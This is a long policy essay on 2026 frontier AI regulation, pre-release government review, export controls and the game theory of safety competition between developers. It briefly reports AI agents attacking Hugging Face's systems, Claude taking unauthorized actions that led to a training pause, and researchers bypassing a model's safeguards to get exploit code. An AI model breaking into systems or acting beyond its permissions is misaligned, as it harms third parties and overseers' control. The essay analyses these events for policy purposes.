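OpenAI's position had moved further by autumn. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), warned of "policy creep" in the states and argued that a patchwork of laws would waste start-ups' money. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for compulsory federal rules based on capability and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. Two concerned the people who would assess and audit AI companies. A third would make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal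 screening standards, which could hinder a bioweapons plot, and the suppliers rather than OpenAI would bear the expense. The fourth dealt with chatbots for children.

Lehane also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models breach. That duty would have applied to OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He attributed the new endorsements to the recent jump in capabilities. The attack had also damaged OpenAI's reputation, which gave the company a second reason to be seen asking for rules.

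### Objections from both sides

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that compute thresholds cover more companies as chips get cheaper. His objection is weaker against the June framework, which imposes duties only on companies that also earn or spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Sacks has interests of his own, since venture capitalists profit when start-ups avoid compliance costs.

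Some safety advocates thought the draft far too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to its terms and to the decision to circulate it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that legislators had asked to see the June ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Even so, a first draft has influence because it gives legislators a text to start from, and everyone else must argue to change it.

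The definition of a serious incident in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, closely resembles the one in Anthropic's framework. The resemblance is limited evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, because both definitions largely repeat California's SB 53, and a legislator could have arrived at that text without consulting Anthropic.

In December 2025 the Trump administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that regulation would hold American companies back in competing with China. Blocking these laws would relieve both large and small developers of a burden, but would leave the public with only the protection that companies chose to provide.

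The companies respond to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that their proposals exempt the firms they are accused of wanting to crush. Lehane wants the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and warns against turning frontier safety into a policy against open-weight models. He adds that the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism, and Anthropic's framework would let a developer challenge a penalty in court.

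The reply is convincing about small firms. Neither plan would make Cedar pay $5 million, though that also means neither would necessarily stop a terrorist from using Cedar's model. The reply is less convincing about competition among large firms, where the details can favour whoever wrote them. In 2026 Anthropic asked for a regulator that could stop its sales, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. OpenAI's record is more mixed, since the company accepted compulsory tests but kept the final decision on release for itself.

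### Fairer designs and their costs

A law could use a compute threshold for most developers and let an agency designate dangerous models below it, as the EU does. Such a law could cover Cedar. But Cedar would not know before training whether the law would apply, and its competitors would have a strong incentive to lobby the agency to designate its model.

Legislators could instead require a short screening test from every developer above a low threshold, and the full programme only from those whose models do badly. A $100,000 test would cost Cedar 0.2% of its revenue instead of 10%. But a threshold low enough to cover Cedar would also make many developers of harmless models pay for the test. Short tests also go out of date, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did, so screening could send many harmless models on to the full programme.

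Cost sharing would treat small firms more fairly without exempting them. If testing Alder's and Cedar's models cost $10 million in total and each firm paid in proportion to its revenue, Cedar would owe about $50,000 and Alder the rest. Anthropic's framework suggests a common industry fund of this kind, and assigning evaluators at random so that developers can't choose a lenient one. But Alder would be paying to test a competitor's model, and an evaluator that got 99.5% of its money from Alder might hesitate to offend it. Taxpayers could pay instead, which would remove that pressure but move the cost to people who may never use either product.

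Thresholds also need regular revision. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which may take a year or more to act. In November 2026, the state announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An agency that could change the thresholds itself could respond faster to disclosures like Kaplan's. But developers would find it harder to plan a training run, and companies would have a new chance to lobby at every revision.

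No change of threshold will make Elm, a foreign developer, pay a fine, so a different approach is needed. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. A similar law could require an American cloud company to have Elm's model tested before hosting it. The cloud company would then pay to test a model it didn't build, and hospitals that rent the model would pay more or lose access. The rule would not reach a gang that runs the model on its own machines.

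## Government review before release, decided company by company

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no federal law required American developers to submit a frontier model for testing. President Trump responded with an executive order, which directs federal agencies but can't by itself create new legal duties for companies. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected a draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the draft.

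### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners.

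The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order does not require developers to notify the government, though accounts of it differ on this point. The text lists what developers "would be able to" do, sets no penalty for not participating, and rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress, and the order cites no statute that provides it.

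Some summaries also understate the possible delay. King & Spalding and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describe the 30 days as a period before public release. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order has no procedure for objections, and it gives the government no power to delay a release and developers no right to contest a finding. Under its terms, a company could hear on day 30 that its model was dangerous and release it on day 31. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting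 models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export control. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item needs an export licence. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

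The stated reason was national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the concern. The likely cause came out through Anthropic and the press. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Rasser calls this a competitor's private report. Amazon does build its own models, but it also sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud service, so it also stood to lose some business from the withdrawal.

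According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability. But Anthropic was judging its own product while it was off the market, and Rasser noted in July that it was still unclear whether anyone independent had validated Amazon's claims.

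The government still had reason to be cautious. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. A bypass that worked broadly would have given any subscriber those abilities, and officials had about a day to judge how broadly this one worked.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models,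 along with staff and computing power for testing them. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter or the promises mattered more.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the release while the administration built its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 partners, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

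According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The two cases did differ legally, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. But Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to the delay. OpenAI had also just seen the government take a rival's product off the market. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes similar pressure behind an earlier White House request over Mythos. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but would have risked worsening an already poor relationship.

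Public facts explain part of the difference between the two cases. Fable 5 was already on sale, and someone had reported a weakness in its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 was unreleased and officials could limit it by asking. Cooperation before launch doesn't explain much, because Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. It is also unclear why officials didn't first ask Anthropic to repair the weakness.

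Some observers suspect that politics influenced the government's treatment of Anthropic. Rasser recounts that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after it tried to restrict the uses of its models. Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at a libertarian think tank, thought the administration's priorities had shifted towards "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, though his argument doesn't depend on it. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had better relations with the Pentagon, and this suggests that animosity can't be the whole explanation.

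### Secret criteria and lost customers

The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The US non-profit Protect Democracy sued a month later for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still withholding the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

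Some of the companies under review know more about the framework than the public does. The order told agencies to design it "with AI developers", and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. According to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, and open-source developers were largely left out. Officials had good reason to consult the leading laboratories, which know the most about the models. But a company that has seen the criteria can plan its safeguards and launch date around them, while a newcomer may learn what officials want only after it has finished a model.

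The framework leaves open-weight models out of the review, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains, and it was never meant to handle Chinese laboratories. Alder, the hypothetical company with a hosted model, might therefore wait weeks for permission to sell a model it could withdraw in an hour. Birch could immediately publish the weights of an equally capable model, and nobody could recall them.

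A delay of a few weeks is expensive because frontier models don't stay ahead for long. Fable 5 came out 30 days before the general release of GPT-5.6, but because of the shutdown Anthropic could sell it for only about 11 of those days. Customers were affected too, including Legion LegalTech, which had been using Anthropic's models. It sued over the directive on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. Rasser warns that unpredictable shutdowns also encourage foreign customers to move to Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind.

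Secrecy has a security purpose, however. If the hacking tests were published, hostile actors could learn which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which American systems are exposed to them. A developer could also train its model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, and perhaps the pass mark, but not how long a review takes, which companies take part or what law the government relies on, since none of that would help anyone plan an attack. Secret reviews also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be a target for theft.

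### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in his October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), that the government now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. He writes that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen the framework, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

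Conner made this case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the shutdown of Fable 5 is an implicit threat to any company that refuses. He fears favouritism, for example if a president held back one company's model and let through a competitor's in which his family had invested. Yet he allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model.

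The administration rejects this description. Shortly before GPT-5.6's general release, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing was entirely up to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

That is an accurate account of the order, but it was the Commerce Department's letter that took Fable 5 off the market, and the letter did require an export licence. Lutnick announced on 30 June that the licence was "no longer required". Its legal basis is unsettled. When a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so this use may not count as an export. Legion argues that no statute authorised the directive. Unless a court agrees, a developer has to assume that refusing a request could mean losing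 its product, which for the developer is hard to distinguish from needing a licence.

Conner's critique has support outside the left. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry, which had bet on Trump's hands-off approach, had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

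### Deadlines, reasons and appeal

*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument, made after the shutdown, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no standard for when to use it. Rasser wants Congress to provide one by creating a review agency around CAISI, the government's existing testing body. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and give written findings. If a credible, acute threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

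Rasser also proposes matching the remedy to the finding:

| What the review finds | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around a safeguard | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate uplift for misuse | Release with conditions, to fewer users and with better records of use |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions while the developer fixes the problem |
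| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Under these rules, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale while Anthropic trained its new filter, if the 72-hour check had found that the bypass was narrow. If the bypass had been broad, attackers could have used it during the check.

Officials would need an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to discover. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but companies would still be writing the scale used to judge their own models.

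Partial remedies also work only if the developer can apply them, and in June Anthropic could not. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to be able to throttle or suspend a model as well as shut it down, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

A compulsory review would delay releases too. Rasser replies that it would mostly run alongside the tests developers already do, and that companies can plan for a delay they know about. But they can plan only if the agency keeps to its schedule. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An overloaded agency would either miss its deadlines or approve models it had barely examined. Letting developers go ahead when CAISI is late, as OpenAI proposed, would put untested models in public use.

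Conner would add a possible congressional override and wants disclosure and court review to also cover restrictions on open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include the constitutional protections for speech, although it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Anthropic has asked for a transparent process set out in law and applied equally to all frontier developers. If the government published its reasons, a company could check whether officials had treated a rival the same way, but the rival could also show customers an official list of the company's weaknesses. A right of appeal helps less if courts are slow. Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In a market that moves this fast, a time limit on the government's order may protect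 a developer better than a lawsuit.

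## Why competitors weaken safety requirements they say they support

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for federal rules that would bind every large frontier developer. Until such rules exist, each company decides how much to spend on protection, knowing that a rival may spend less. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a company may sincerely want a safeguard and still decline to adopt it.

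### One filter, two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Hazel, sell competing hosted models. Each is deciding whether to add a filter that would stop a terrorist group from getting help with an attack. The numbers that follow are invented and are in millions of dollars.

The filter costs a company c = 10. If only one company adopts it, customers annoyed by wrongful blocks take s = 15 of business to its competitor. If either model lacks the filter, the group uses that model, and each company suffers a harm h, for example because the public loses trust in AI and governments respond with hasty laws.

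| Who adopts | Alder's result | If h = 50 | If h = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −c | −10 | −10 |
| Only Alder | −c − s − h | −75 | −40 |
| Only Hazel | s − h | −35 | 0 |
| Neither | −h | −50 | −15 |

Leaving aside the harm h, adopting the filter always leaves Alder worse off by 25. Alder pays 10 for it and either loses 15 of business to Hazel or gives up the chance to take 15 from Hazel. Adopting the filter avoids h only if Hazel adopts it too.

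When h is 50, Alder adopts if it expects Hazel to, because losing 10 is better than losing 35. If it expects Hazel to hold out, it also holds out, because losing 50 is better than losing 75. The companies can settle on both adopting or neither adopting, though each loses 40 more if neither adopts. Both outcomes remain possible for any h above 25. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

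When h is 15, Alder does better without the filter whatever Hazel does. Hazel reasons the same way, so neither adopts it and each loses 15, although each would have lost only 10 if both had adopted it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever h is between 10 and 25.

If h is only 5, each company loses 5 without the filter and 10 with it, so both prefer no filter. The attack may still do enormous damage to other people, but the companies ignore that damage because h includes only the harm to them.

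Even when h is large, Alder's decision depends on how likely Hazel is to adopt, which Alder has to guess. Adopting costs 25 for certain and saves h only if Hazel also adopts, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that Hazel adopts is greater than 25 divided by h. Alder needs to be more than 50% sure of Hazel when h is 50, and more than 83% sure when h is 30. Extra rivals make adopting harder to justify, since the group needs only one unfiltered model. If Alder had nine rivals and each was independently 95% likely to adopt, there would be only about a 63% chance that all nine would adopt.

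### What liability and common rules change

Liability raises the harm that a company bears. Suppose h is 15, and a court would make any company without the filter pay another 20 after an attack. Alder would then adopt the filter if it thought there was a better than one in three chance that Hazel would. If the damages were above 25, Alder would adopt the filter whatever Hazel did, because the damages alone would exceed what it saved by going without it.

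Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. Victims might struggle to show which model the attackers had used. A start-up worth $50 million has little reason to fear a billion-dollar judgment more than a $50 million one, since either would bankrupt it.

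A binding rule that covers both companies removes s, because neither has to adopt the filter alone. With h at 15, the rule leaves each company 5 better off, so Alder could sincerely campaign for a law requiring the filter while refusing to adopt it voluntarily. The law would still need enforcement, because a company that secretly went without the filter would gain 10. If inspectors caught one cheat in five, the fine would have to exceed 50 to deter cheating. With h at 5, the rule would leave each company 5 worse off, and both would have a commercial reason to oppose it.

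The example also assumes that both companies would lose the same amount from the filter. Birch publishes its model's weights and might lose 40 if a rule made it stop. If h is 15, Birch would prefer no rule, even if it feared the attack as much as Alder did.

### Racing against a known rival

Neither company is ahead in the filter example, but *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between unequal teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so if the winner chose 0.3, the risk is 70%.

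The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, both know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. The leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3, because above that the other team could win by dropping its own precautions. If the teams were equally capable, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6, since the team behind would rather lose to a fairly safe winner than win with a dangerous AI.

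Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that more information can raise it too. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses safety of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages a third, so the average risk is two thirds. The risk is higher because teams that know they are close can tell whether cutting safety would decide the race.

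This finding is about knowing a rival's capabilities, not its safeguards. If Alder learns from a public leaderboard that Hazel is close behind, it has a reason to cut safety in the 2016 model. But an audit of Hazel's filter could make Alder confident enough to adopt its own.

The model fits a race to a single decisive technology better than it fits misuse, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm. A terrorist can also use an AI system from a developer that is behind in the race. But the model's basic premise, that developers give up some safety for speed, has wide support. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the model among several works that argue for it.

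### Would restraint be rational for the United States and China?

Governments face a similar choice about whole AI programmes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. With these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

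They reject the numbers, arguing that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that winning might not bring the dominance racers expect. If, for illustration, these dangers took 2 points off both states' scores whenever either one raced, racing alone would score 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the dilemma would become a stag hunt. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes competition between the two countries as a stag hunt in which the stag is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

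In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, that is true only while each state expects the other to hold back too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained. She wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither government has to rely on trust. Compliance would be difficult to check. Public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models were typically too high, even without a treaty that might give Anthropic a reason to mislead inspectors.

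The argument also depends on how each government values a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. A government that sees second place as a disaster will accept great danger to avoid it. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such a government has a selfish reason to hold back, because rivals who come to see American AI as a severe threat might take extreme preventive action, even if the technology could never give America the dominance they fear.

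An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a military technology race is, the more sense a truce makes. This can be consistent with the 2016 model, in which a close race is the most dangerous kind. Two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 face certain disaster if they race, and each has an even chance of winning if both maintain full safety, so a truce is worth most to them. But either team could then win by reducing its safety slightly, so their truce is also the easiest to break.

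These obstacles are smaller when the aim is only to deny help to terrorists, because each country risks little by acting first. Mutual restraint on frontier AI, however, requires each country to give up part of a possible lead.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies have written the logic of the filter example into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

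OpenAI's reason is that a rival without safeguards raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Alder is in the same position in the filter example if Hazel refuses to adopt the filter, because adopting it would leave Alder 25 worse off and prevent nothing. The conditions make OpenAI's clause much stricter than a general right to match competitors. OpenAI must also announce a change, which gives critics a chance to object, although its leadership makes the final decision.

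Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. A post on an AI safety forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The conditions leave a weakness when several companies have such a clause. Suppose Alder's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, Hazel's stop 90%, and those of a third company with an equally capable model stop 40%. Alder and Hazel could both drop to 41% and remain more protective than the third company. Each could argue that the change added little risk because attackers could already use the third company's model. But attackers may not know about that model or be able to get access to it, so the companies might underestimate the harm.

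Other companies' policies contain similar reasoning. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do far less good if only one developer adopted them. Meta's policy that year asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the answer could change if a rival released an equally dangerous model.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

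In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic weakened it in February 2026, replacing it with one list of measures it plans to take whatever others do and another of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

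Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the more dangerous capabilities. For a model that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, and would apply them to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model would make such teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but in an appendix on competitors it commits to staying in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

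Under its clause, OpenAI begins with the stricter safeguards and may loosen them if a rival is careless. Anthropic's appendix begins with the measures the company can promise alone and adds to them if its rivals are careful. In the filter example, each company would adopt the filter if the other did, but would need a reliable way to find out whether it had.

Anthropic called the change a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google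 DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators got involved.

Anthropic partly blamed competition, but it also cited unclear test results, slow progress by governments, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. RAND had judged the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent.

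In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). One of the better arguments against the change is in Anthropic's own text, where the company concedes that the situation it feared, in which a responsible company pauses and careless ones race past, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would hold. A promise to pause is also most useful when keeping it puts a company at a disadvantage, because that is when rivals can learn from it that they can be careful too without losing out.

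Anthropic can reply that a promise it expected to break would not have reassured anyone for long. It had found its protections against known chemical and biological weapons affordable, and it kept them. It also agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months describing any gap between its practice and its recommendations. These reports help outsiders criticise the company, but they don't oblige it to stop.

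### Companies that slowed down anyway

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, although the filter example implies that a company will rarely accept a competitive disadvantage alone. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one stage of training its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

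OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might reach the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of its models during training and testing, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Two weeks later, Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic.

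Incidents like these raise h, since a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and angry customers. They fit the theory fairly well. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead at many points.

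Some news reports described the training delay as a delayed release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This pause bears more directly on terrorists and criminals than the training delay does. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

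Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expect it to make much less difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. His group expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

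These estimates measure how long it will be until certain capabilities exist, not how much harder it becomes to misuse or steal a model. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it didn't delay any capability, and pausing a release keeps a capability from the public until the filters are ready. But Anthropic has not published the standard the filters must meet, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the wait will provide.

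Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If investors expected the delay to win customers' trust, then s was smaller than the filter example assumes, or even negative. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially since rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking at Anthropic had circulated that weekend. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in an offering before its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with that much new money can bear a six-week delay more easily than most of its competitors.

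In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader questioned whether the delay was a sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have moved its chips to later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by leaving the race. But a competitor can make the same calculation about itself. If Alder and Hazel each believed it was the careful one, both would keep going, though at least one would be wrong.

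### The race to the top

Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In this account, a company becomes known for a responsible practice, and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good publicity. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

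In the filter example, this lowers s. If the filter attracted enough staff and customers to cut Alder's net loss of business from 15 to 4, adopting it would cost Alder 14 instead of 25. Alder would then adopt it, with h at 15, if it was almost certain that Hazel would too. If the filter brought in more than 10 of extra business, it would pay for itself and Alder would adopt it whatever Hazel did.

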